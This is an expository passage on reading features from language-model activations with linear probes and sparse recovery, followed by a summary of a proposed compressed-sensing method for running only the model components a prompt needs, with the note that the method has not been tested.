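Garg and colleagues construct cases where linear probes work even though all the patterns point in nearly the same direction and every feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to its pattern. Such cases require long patterns or probes, because if all of them have a length close to 1 and ε is small, each probe must point almost the same way as its pattern, and different patterns must be nearly perpendicular. In this framework, the encoder and the decoder of an autoencoder can both contain a feature's true direction,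 because the decoder describes how the layer stores the feature and the encoder describes how to read it.

One reason to expect many features to be linearly accessible is that the next layer begins with weighted sums of these activations, so it can use such features immediately. But Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery across their layers. A model could therefore store features too densely for a linear probe to read and still use them, so a failed linear probe doesn't show that the feature is absent.

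### Predicting which parts a prompt needs

Kiruluta (2026), in *Compressed-Sensing-Guided, Inference-Aware Structured Reduction for Large Language Models*, proposes saving computation by running only the blocks or attention heads that a prompt needs. Before generating each token, the system would measure a small number of random mixtures of internal quantities that take little computation to obtain, then use sparse recovery to infer which parts to run. Finding k active parts among G candidates would take on the order of k log(G/k) measurements, plus a term for the number of sets of active parts that the prompt allows. The system would take more measurements when the model was less certain of the previous token. Kiruluta reports no experiments, only a plan for them, and the paper's table of expected results, including a speed-up of 1.55 to 2 times, consists of estimates. The recovery guarantees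 also assume that the measured quantities are a sparse combination of known patterns, one for each part, and that the active patterns correspond to the parts the model needs. Someone would have to establish both assumptions in a real model before the formula could give a usable number of measurements.
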